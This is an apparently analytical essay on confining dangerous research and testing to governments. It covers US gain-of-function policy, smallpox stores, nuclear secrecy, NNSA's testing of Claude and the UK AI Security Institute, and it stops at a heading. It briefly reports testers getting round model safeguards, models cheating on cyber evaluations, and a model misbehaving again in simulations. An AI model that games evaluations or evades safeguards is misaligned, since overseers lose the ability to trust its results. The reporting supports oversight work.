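In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. The natural virus had killed an estimated 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that H5N1 researchers voluntarily stopped work until early 2013, and that the government published new rules for research with certain pathogens in February of that year.

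The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had paid for the experiments, so the government could restrict similar work by withholding money. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for some research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause affected 18 projects and contracts, seven of which later received exemptions (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

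In 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review system. The White House described how agencies should examine proposals for research that might produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen, and the health department adopted a procedure that December. No other agency adopted one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

Whether the rules covered an experiment depended heavily on definitions. NIH had funded a study in Wuhan, China, that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. Critics thought the 2014 pause should have covered it. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not made it more transmissible. NIH decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 framework applied. The COVID-19 pandemic made this argument much angrier, and people still disagree about whether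 the pandemic began with a laboratory accident.

A broader policy issued in May 2024 would have sent more studies to special review, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a workshop that October with 45 biosafety officers, researchers and others who would have to apply the policy. Participants complained that they could not tell which experiments it covered. They also worried that risky work would move to less regulated places, because the policy applied only to federally funded research.

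The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but Reason (2025) reported signs that the agency was still funding risky virus research. The replacement policy was due in early September and arrived more than ten months late.

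### How the July 2026 policy works

The United States Government (2026) dated its new policy 20 July and released it on 28 July. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by two conditions. First, the work must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. weakening a useful immune response or a vaccine
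3. making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable or easier to transmit or disperse
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Second, the work must be capable of seriously harming society, for instance public health, farming or the economy. Earlier policies relied heavily on lists of pathogens. The new one applies to almost any harmful organism or toxin, so an experiment's likely consequences matter more than which organism or toxin it uses.

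The policy treats borderline work differently. If an experiment could lead to one of the seven outcomes, the researcher and a committee of at least five people at the institution must assess its risks and benefits. They also write a plan to keep the experiment from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. A single government-wide review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. The plan must change the experiment so that it does not produce the dangerous result, and stricter containment is not an acceptable substitute.

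The review body is independent of the researcher and of any one funding agency, but not of the government. The funding agencies set it up, and its members include officials as well as outside experts. Members must have no conflicts of interest, and the body must publish their names and a yearly report on its recommendations.

Most proposals will never reach the review body, because the researcher declares that they raise no concern. The body may audit up to 25% of these negative declarations each year. If it audited the full 25% at random, a researcher who filed one false declaration a year for three years would have a 58% chance of at least one audit (1 − 0.75<sup>3</sup>). If it audited only 5%, the chance would be 14%, and an audit might still miss the problem.

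The penalty is meant to offset those odds. An institution or researcher that breaks the rules can immediately lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies may also hold an employer responsible for a researcher's violation. Losing this funding could hurt a university laboratory that depends on grants more than a fine would.

### What had happened by December 2026

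The ban on funding came first, and the arrangements for applying it were supposed to follow. Counting from the date on the policy, agencies had until 18 October to create the review body and until 17 November to publish guidance. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees and training.

NIH announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until both the guidance and the review body were in place. That was still the position on 12 August, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). By early December, no agency appears to have published the guidance or announced that the body was running, although one may have acted quietly. The guidance may not be late, since the policy gives agencies 120 days in one passage and 180 in another.

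The wording is also inconsistent about which institutions need a committee. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that one section requires a committee only where an institution's federally funded work might become dangerous, while another requires one at any institution that receives federal life-science money. NIH has drafted a separate safety policy that would extend its laboratory guidelines to all biohazards. Comments on NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) closed on 19 October.

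If the review body really isn't operating, a researcher with a paused project has nobody to ask for a decision. A law confining AI tests to public institutions could cause the same problem if it took effect before the public tester was ready.

### Private money and computer work

The government acknowledges in the policy's first footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require further legislation. The ban applies to federal funding, wherever the recipient works. A company that pays for its own experiments can continue them, subject to other laws such as the select-agent rules.

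Grant conditions leave a considerable gap. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens was private, a figure the Congressional Research Service cites. Most of that research presumably does not involve gain of function, so the figure measures how much work grant conditions do not cover rather than how much of it is dangerous.

The policy puts some indirect pressure on private work. An institution that takes federal life-science money must look for dangerous experiments across all its research and report the privately funded ones every year. Institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, but are warned that failing to do so could affect their chances of federal funding later.

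The 2025 order gave officials 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop a strategy for research without federal funding and to propose any legislation the strategy needed. Nearly nine months after that deadline, the new policy still left the question for a working group to explore.

The policy's treatment of computational research matters even more for AI. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including software that designs new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern", meaning certain foreign countries, institutions or people. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent in a laboratory. A White House office is to assemble a group to monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the administration chose not to ban the use of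 AI in hazardous projects.

The ban would therefore not have covered OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss, both because the company paid for the work and because it did the work on computers. Leaving out computer work is a little odd, because the government counts an information hazard among the serious harms that can make an experiment dangerous. But the policy counts that harm only when it comes from research with a biological agent, not when a model provides the same information.

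### The case for the ban and the scientists' objections

The government's case starts with the 2025 order's warning of widespread deaths. The order also blamed the previous administration for weak oversight at home and for funding research in China. The 2026 policy adds that some research should not be done anywhere because its benefits cannot outweigh its risks. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wants everyone in biomedical research to watch for such risks and to be accountable for reporting them. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), presents the policy as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones.

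Many scientists share the worry about accidents. An altered virus could evade existing immunity and treatments, and the people it infected would have had no say in the experiment. Some researchers also think most of the benefits could come from safer methods, such as vaccines that work against many strains or experiments on less hazardous substitutes.

Supporters of the research answer that viruses mutate anyway, and that knowing which changes are dangerous helps health agencies decide which vaccines to make and stockpile. They also warn that a harmless substitute may not behave like the real virus. Neither side has the data to settle the dispute, partly because nobody collects all the reports of American laboratory accidents in one place.

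The complaints about the policy itself are easier to judge. ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objects to its broad definitions, its ambiguous line between dangerous and potentially dangerous work, and its high penalties. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asks what gap another oversight committee would fill.

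Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who wants stricter controls, has doubts about the policy. He told Reardon (2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*) that agencies could apply it in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to chill all research on infectious disease.

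虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of Reardon's article, gives examples of what broad definitions can catch. NIH paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of which involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Some of the others studied antibodies without using a pathogen directly. Gronvall adds that scientists often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it.

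The government's claim to have written one clear standard is therefore premature. Work counts as having dangerous potential if experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", and reasonable experts will disagree about what likelihood is non-trivial. Published decisions from the review body might eventually clarify the threshold. Until then, a five-year penalty gives cautious institutions a reason to drop projects that the government never meant to stop.

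### Who pays for the tests

Some gain-of-function researchers and some AI testers create a hazard in order to study it, often without knowing how bad it will be. Researchers in both fields argue about whether they could learn enough from a harmless substitute.

A funding ban constrains virologists because many of them depend on federal grants, but AI companies mostly pay for their own tests. If Congress copied the biological rule and refused to fund tests for dangerous capabilities, it would stop CAISI and university researchers with federal grants while leaving OpenAI and Anthropic free to continue. The rule would therefore push testing out of public institutions instead of confining it to them.

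The biological rule applies to scientists in the government's own laboratories, so a federal virologist may not do an experiment that a company could legally pay for. The United States has withdrawn public money from its most dangerous virus research rather than moving that research into public institutions, and there is no sign that it plans to reserve such work for a government laboratory.

A law confining AI elicitation to public institutions would have to regulate companies directly, as the select-agent rules do. The government could also make compliance a condition of its contracts with AI companies, but a company could refuse the contracts if it valued its freedom more.

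### Whether the hazard would exist anyway

A ban on gain-of-function research can stop a laboratory from creating an altered virus that may never arise otherwise, although supporters of the research say nature might eventually produce it. A finished AI model, by contrast, has its capabilities before anyone tests it, so refusing to measure them does not remove them. The closest equivalent to making a more dangerous virus is often training the next model, which a rule on testing would not restrict.

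Some elicitation does add to the danger, and how much it adds depends on what an attacker could do with the products of the test that they couldn't do without them. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers would need $2 million and six months to retrain an open-weight model for some harmful purpose. Stealing a tester's retrained copy would save them both, but stealing only a list of the model's exam answers would save them almost nothing, because they could ask the model the questions themselves.

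The Wuhan dispute depended on the same kind of comparison, since one side thought the original virus could already do what mattered. AI testers have an advantage because they can often measure the difference. OpenAI's results with gpt-oss suggest that the specialised training added little danger in 2025. A more capable model or better training material could give a very different result.

### Whether anyone can contain the result

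An escaped virus can spread without help, and nobody can recall it. A stolen model file is just as hard to recall, but the thief still has to run it and use what it produces, which gives police and defenders some chance to intervene. Most laboratory releases harm nobody, however, and a stolen model may be no more capable than one that is free to download.

Cyber agents come closer to an escaped virus because they can act on outside systems during a test. However, AISI could stop its agents by ending the run, whereas a laboratory has no such control over an outbreak. This difference favours strict isolation and monitoring over the approach of the 2026 policy, under which better containment does not justify allowing dangerous work.

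The comparison therefore fits some kinds of elicitation much better than others.

| Kind of elicitation | What the test adds | Fit with gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|
| Putting written questions to a finished model | Nothing to the model, though the records may help an attacker | Poor |
| Turning off refusals or filters | Easier access to abilities the model already has | Partial, and closer if the tester saves a separate copy |
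| Uplift trials with people | Knowledge that participants take home | Partial for hazardous tasks, poor for harmless ones |
| Running cyber agents that could reach real systems | Actions that may harm outsiders during the test | Partial: it resembles a laboratory escape, but people can stop it |
| Retraining a model to be better at something dangerous | A more dangerous model that someone could steal | Good |
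| Using a model to discover new attacks or design new hazards | Dangerous information that might not otherwise exist | Good, although defenders may need the information |

For the last two kinds, AI regulators could borrow an ethical principle from the debate over viruses, that researchers should run a dangerous experiment only if they cannot answer the question with a safer one. A developer might first retrain its model on a harmless branch of biology and measure how much it improves. If the improvement is tiny, retraining on hazardous material may not be worth the risk. If it is large, an outside reviewer could decide whether to allow the dangerous test and how to secure the result.

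That reviewer would have to be quick, because a 90-day review would use up most of the time it can take an open-weight model to catch up with a closed one. The biological policy allows faster reviews, within 30 days, for emergencies and national security. AI might routinely need reviews that fast.

The policy's rule for unexpected results would also need to change for AI testing. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research must halt it at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A virologist can then destroy the sample, but stopping an AI test leaves the ability in the original model, which customers may already be using. The duty to report would therefore do more good than the duty to halt, provided the person who received the report could require stronger safeguards or delay a release.

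## Smallpox and nuclear weapon design

Governments already keep work with the smallpox virus and nuclear weapon design largely to themselves. Only two laboratories in the world, both government-owned, may hold the virus. US law makes information about how to design a nuclear weapon secret, even if a private citizen works it out alone. Both arrangements have lasted for decades, long enough to show what a public monopoly depends on and how it can fail.

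### The two smallpox stores

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination ended it. The last natural infection was in 1977. A year later, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham died of smallpox that almost certainly came from a laboratory in her building. The World Health Organization (WHO) pressed laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over. By the mid-1980s, the only declared stocks were at the CDC in Atlanta and at an institute in Moscow. The Moscow collection moved to VECTOR, a state research centre in Siberia, in 1994.

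Most laboratories had little reason to resist, since the disease was gone and they no longer needed the virus. The agreement is based on resolutions of the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, which cannot force a state to comply. The penalties come from national laws. In the United States, anyone who possesses or makes the virus without authorisation faces at least 25 years in prison.

The two laboratories need WHO's approval for their experiments. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, a committee of experts oversees all work with the live virus, the inspections, and the distribution of the virus's DNA to other scientists. A scientific subcommittee reviews the proposals. Few are ambitious. WHO reported that all the live-virus projects the subcommittee approved for 2013–2014 were extensions of existing ones. The programme for 2020–2023 included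 reading the genomes of stored samples and improving diagnostic tests. The Assembly has repeatedly put off destroying the last stocks. In 2024 it agreed to keep them for research, and it plans to revisit the question by 2029.

Since 2007 WHO has also had a mandate to inspect both sites every two years. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* explains that independent experts usually visit after a laboratory has shut down and decontaminated for maintenance, so that they can enter rooms that are otherwise off limits. They also read documents and question staff. WHO then publishes a report with the sensitive parts removed, which can embarrass a laboratory, but it has no power to close one. In spring 2026 the inspectors found nothing at the CDC that needed immediate correction, but asked for a plan to deal with lesser points, according to WHO (2026). An earlier report, WHO (2017),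 gave the CDC 30 days to produce such a plan and stressed that the CDC remained responsible for the virus.

The inspectors have not kept to the timetable. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists eight visits to the CDC and seven to VECTOR between March 2009 and May 2026. Five of the 13 gaps between visits lasted nearly three years or more. The longest was at VECTOR, which has no listed visit for the four years and eight months between February 2019 and October 2023. The pandemic presumably explains much of that gap, but it occurred in a regime with only two sites to inspect.

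### Forgotten vials and an explosion

On 1 July 2014, staff clearing out a cold-storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found six vials labelled as smallpox. The room belonged to a laboratory of the Food and Drug Administration, and the vials probably dated from the 1950s. Tests at the CDC showed that two still held live virus. Nobody was infected, and the CDC later destroyed the vials with WHO witnesses present.

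The official account of where smallpox was kept had been wrong for about three decades, and the missing virus was on a government campus. WHO's inspectors could not have found it because they visit only the two declared sites. A law that confined dangerous AI tests to public bodies would face the same problem with old transcripts and retrained models on company servers. Someone would have to search for these files, which are easier to overlook than a box of vials.

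A gas cylinder exploded during repairs at VECTOR in September 2019, starting a fire, breaking windows and burning a worker. Russian officials said nobody had been handling dangerous pathogens in the area, and there is no evidence that any virus escaped. But outsiders had to take much of this on trust, since the next inspection WHO lists was four years later.

According to *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus (smallpox) collection*, a reposted WHO committee report, the CDC keeps 360 distinct smallpox samples in two long-term stores, and one of the freezers was out of order for four months in 2021.

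The most serious failure may have been deliberate. VECTOR was once part of Biopreparat, as Wikipedia's *State Research Center of Virology and Biotechnology VECTOR* notes. Biopreparat was the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons organisation. Its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, who moved to the United States in 1992, said the Soviet Union had developed smallpox as a weapon while publicly supporting its eradication. If he was right, one of the two governments trusted with the virus was preparing to use it, a danger that confinement could not address because it protects people only from those outside the monopoly.

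### The reconstruction of horsepox

Neither the inspections nor the American ban applied to work in Canada that recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is not considered a serious danger to people. Virologists at the University of Alberta, led by David Evans, built the virus from DNA made to order. Tonix, an American drug company, paid for the work because it wanted a better smallpox vaccine. Evans told WHO's committee about the work in 2016, and the team published its paper in January 2018.

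Critics thought the paper would make it easier for someone to rebuild smallpox, and doubted that the world needed the vaccine. Evans countered that scientists had been building smaller viruses in this way for years, so experts learned little from the result that they could not have predicted. Both may be right, since a demonstration that doesn't surprise a virologist can still be useful to someone who had not thought of trying.

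Either way, the two-site agreement was weakened, because guarding samples achieves less once laboratories can build related viruses without any. WHO had partly anticipated this. The Scientist reported on an early committee proposal to let other laboratories work with fragments of up to a fifth of the smallpox genome, and WHO now treats that share as the most they may hold. But WHO relies on national governments and the companies that make DNA to enforce its DNA rules. Building viruses from DNA is also useful. At its 2021 meeting, the committee noted that scientists in one country had rebuilt the COVID-19 virus from its published sequence before the first case there, which WHO presented as a benefit for developing vaccines and tests quickly.

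Nobody outside the horsepox project had the authority to weigh its risk before it began. That mattered more than the private funding, since a public laboratory could have done the same experiment and published it. The comparable step in AI testing is retraining a model on a harmless subject with a method that would work equally well on a dangerous one. A rule that covers only the dangerous subject would not apply to that retraining.

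### Design information that is secret from the start

For nuclear weapons, American law controls information as well as material. The Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946 and rewritten in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and on the production of the special materials they need, unless the government has declassified it. Unlike most government secrets, which an official must classify, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, so lawyers call it "born secret". Disclosing it with intent to harm the United States can bring a life sentence.

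The courts have barely tested how far this law reaches. In 1979 the government won a temporary order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had compiled from unclassified sources and interviews. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the law can stop someone who never had access to secret information from publishing.

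If a company got its own model to produce a nuclear weapon design, the transcript might be Restricted Data even though nothing had leaked, and the staff who read it might lack the required clearance. No court appears to have decided whether a model's output counts, but the definition is broad enough that a cautious company would not want to risk a ruling. Although the law doesn't mention AI, it comes close to confining this kind of elicitation to public institutions.

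Private firms are not entirely excluded from nuclear weapons work. Contractors run the American nuclear weapons laboratories, and in June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, announced a cloud computing system for secret Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services (NNSA 2026). NNSA decides who gets access, including some company employees.

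### How NNSA tested Claude

NNSA agreed to test Anthropic's models in early 2024. In April its experts began trying to get Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to reveal dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top-secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. Neither side disclosed the findings.

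After a year of tests, the two began to build a filter. NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could simply hand over its files. Anthropic describes how they got round this:

1. NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons rather than energy, medicine or policy, at a level of classification that let Anthropic's staff read it.
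2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or harmless.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, and ran them through the classifier.
4. NNSA checked whether the labels were right, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the classifier was tested on more than 300 prompts. It caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

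Those three percentages are consistent only if about three-quarters of the prompts were concerning. Of the 300 prompts, then, roughly 220 were concerning, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would still flag none of 80 about one time in twenty, so "no false alarms" is weaker evidence than it sounds.

This matters because nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that users hold 100,000 harmless conversations and ten concerning ones. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will produce 1,000 false alarms and nine or ten real catches, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be worth acting on. Anthropic did see false alarms once it began using the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, for instance when news from the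 Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The only successes Anthropic described were catches of its own testers, who did not know the classifier was running. This was a fair but small blind test, and it does not measure how often real attackers try.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the promise that Claude won't help build a bomb "security theater", because a model that never saw nuclear secrets in training has none to reveal. But the journalist in 1979 worked from public material, and she may underrate what a model could assemble the same way. NNSA's testers are in a position to know whether she is right, but they cannot tell anyone.

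### What Anthropic could not learn

Anthropic does not itself test its models for nuclear weapons capabilities. In its February 2026 safety report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that NNSA gives it "only high-level metrics and guidance" and that it does not publish the results. Anthropic presumably learns whether NNSA is worried, but not which answers caused the worry or how the testers obtained them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, covers four categories of catastrophic risk, including two on chemical and biological weapons but none on nuclear weapons.

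Anthropic is far more open about biology. For Claude Mythos 5, it published the results of several exercises using a model with reduced safeguards. In one, five teams of three people planned a biological catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps. Outsiders can debate whether that exercise was hard enough, but they cannot judge the nuclear weapons testing of the model because they do not know how hard NNSA tried.

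Still, the arrangement partly answers an objection to confinement, that a developer cannot build a safeguard against an ability it may not examine. NNSA kept the dangerous details and passed on a list that was good enough to build a filter from. The filter was announced in August 2025, well over a year after the first tests, and by then Anthropic was selling a newer generation of models. The delay did limited harm because the filter screens conversations and works with any model. A similar delay would matter much more for a safeguard that had to be trained into each new model, or for a decision about whether to release one.

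Relying on one public tester also exposes the work to politics. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that the Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with the company. It is unclear what happened to the nuclear testing. If it stopped, no private evaluator could lawfully have taken over the classified part.

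### Few holders, scarce material, old secrets

No group outside a government is known to have built a nuclear weapon, and there has been no smallpox outbreak since 1978. Three conditions made these monopolies workable, though neither smallpox nor nuclear weapon design fully meets them.

| Condition | Smallpox | Nuclear weapon design | Other dangerous biology | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
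| Few holders | Two declared sites | Nine states with weapons | Hundreds of laboratories, and nature | Anyone with a computer |
| Scarce material | Yes, but less so since horsepox | Yes | Seldom | No |
| Knowledge the state already kept secret | Little of it | Much of it | A small part | Some unreported flaws and details of classified networks |

The scarcity of weapons-grade uranium and plutonium probably did the most to keep terrorists from using leaked nuclear secrets. Secrecy slowed the spread of weapon designs, but secrets have leaked repeatedly, beginning with Soviet spies in the 1940s, and the article that the government tried to suppress in 1979 has been in print ever since. Building a weapon also requires material that takes an industrial effort to produce and that inspectors can look for. In a field without scarce material, secrecy would have to prevent misuse by itself, and its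 record on its own is poor.

Most of biology does not meet that standard, because many American institutions hold select agents, which often occur in nature too, and scientists have published most of what is known about them. Smallpox is the exception. A government could reserve tests specifically about smallpox for itself with little harm, because companies could learn nearly as much by asking a model about other viruses. The same goes for tests that depend on classified knowledge of past weapons programmes. But companies would still have to test models on the rest of biology, which carries most of the risk.

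Cyber testing resembles these cases even less. The material is ordinary software, and an attacker can often practise on a copy at home. A government can lock up its plutonium, but it cannot stop someone else from finding a software flaw it has hoarded. In June 2026, after Washington restricted Anthropic's newest models, more than 100 security experts and executives wrote that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Many of them already used other companies' models or open-source ones, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). They wanted the restriction lifted, so they had a reason to play down how special the models were, but their claim that alternatives exist is easy to check. A state can sensibly reserve for itself only the tests on its own classified networks,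 and nobody else could lawfully run those tests anyway.

The weights of the strongest closed AI models resemble plutonium for a while, in that they are scarce, hard to produce and held by a few companies. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, points out that states developed and controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private firms lead in AI. Participants doubted that a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would suit AI.

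To be in the same position with AI, a government would have to take the models away from their owners. Laboratories handed over their smallpox because they had no further use for it, but an AI company needs its model every day, both to sell and to build the next one. If the government took over only the testing, the company would keep the model, and its engineers could still discover a dangerous capability while trying to improve the model's chemistry or coding.

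## The UK AI Security Institute

NNSA uses secrets that few others may hold to test AI models for one kind of weapon. AISI tests for a wider range of risks, including cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and is one of the largest and best-funded government bodies that test AI. If any existing institution could take over dangerous-capability testing from the companies, it would probably be AISI, but for now it needs their permission to test their models.

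### Testing by agreement

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as a research organisation rather than a regulator. AISI's website lists it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), although government pages from October 2026 name a reorganised science department. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could change this. It also cannot order a company to delay a release.

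Ministers have become more willing to talk about legislation. In October 2025, asked about giving AISI binding powers, Baroness Lloyd said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). By July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was telling Parliament that a law might eventually form part of the government's approach (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). That October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). Yet on 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

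AISI's funding is more secure than its access to AI models. DSIT (2025) planned to give AISI £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to maintain its current operations. That is roughly $80 million a year, or eight times what CAISI receives. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for AI testing, cyber defence and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, but the government has not said how much AISI will get.

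The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). After joining, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his shares in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest.

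### What developers give it

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have given AISI their main recent models before release. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to make public. Developers also give AISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and have let it test the monitors they use to watch their own AI agents.

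The access has limits. AISI says it has a privileged view of how companies develop their models, but The Star reports that the institute's researchers are not told how the leading models are trained. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety work but keep their training methods secret. A tester who doesn't know what went into a model will find it harder to guess where to look for dangerous abilities.

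When AISI finds a problem, it tells the developer, which tries to fix it and reports back. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute's testers have found dozens of vulnerabilities this way before release. AISI can also warn Britain's security agencies or publish its findings, but if the developer decides to launch anyway, it can do nothing more. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes Narayan's advice to companies in October, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", which they are free to ignore.

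### Seventeen days without new models

In July 2026 a House of Commons committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that Anthropic had now declined twice in a month to submit a model.

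The administration dropped the request after 17 days, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports, and by 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again. During the short interruption, AISI finished the security changes that followed its own July incident and published a study of GPT-6 Astra. Still, a foreign government had decided what Britain's public evaluator could see, and AISI had no legal means of objecting.

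Both sides of the dispute were governments, so a rule confining tests to public institutions would also have to specify which country's institutions could run them. The country where the developer is based would have the strongest claim.

### How it tests

In biology and chemistry, AISI first asks a model questions to test whether it can give instructions, solve practical problems or coach someone through a task. Another AI model marks the answers against a guide written by specialists, and staff check its marking against scores from human experts. AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from these automated tests alone. If the results are worrying, specialists question the model themselves, sometimes following a set scenario and sometimes pursuing a broad goal in whatever way seems promising. The most demanding stage can include an uplift study on harmless tasks.

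This saves time, but a danger that the first stage misses may never reach the later ones. AISI acknowledged in 2024 that it did not know how often the first-stage tests would miss one.

Some of the AI Security Institute's biological work examines safeguards rather than people. In October 2026 it reported on removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight models that work with proteins. The method was effective and left the models' other abilities largely intact, but further training might undo it. A second study tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will achieve less.

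AISI tests cyber capabilities with short tasks at four levels of difficulty and with simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One network, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. A high score may therefore overstate a model's skill, so someone has to check how the model got it.

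### What it has found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested more than 30 models in its first two years but shared the results mainly with the companies and within government, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI published the Trends Report in December 2025 and had not announced a second edition by late October 2026.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly one time in ten in early 2024. Safeguards had also improved. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round them had risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. But the testers still found a way round the safeguards on every system they tried. In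 spring 2026, they took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

These figures are hard to compare with the developers' own. Many of AISI's tests are private, and each company has its own set, so two scores for one model seldom measure the same thing. The closest match is in tests of behaviour rather than ability. AISI and Anthropic each simulated the situations in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved, and both found that it often did so again. This agreement suggests that Anthropic reported honestly on this point, though it already knew that AISI had seen the behaviour.

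A better comparison would use a test that both sides can run, such as ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. In each of its 41 tasks, a model tries to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. AISI has already used it on a model from a company that may not have helped at all.

### Testing Kimi K3

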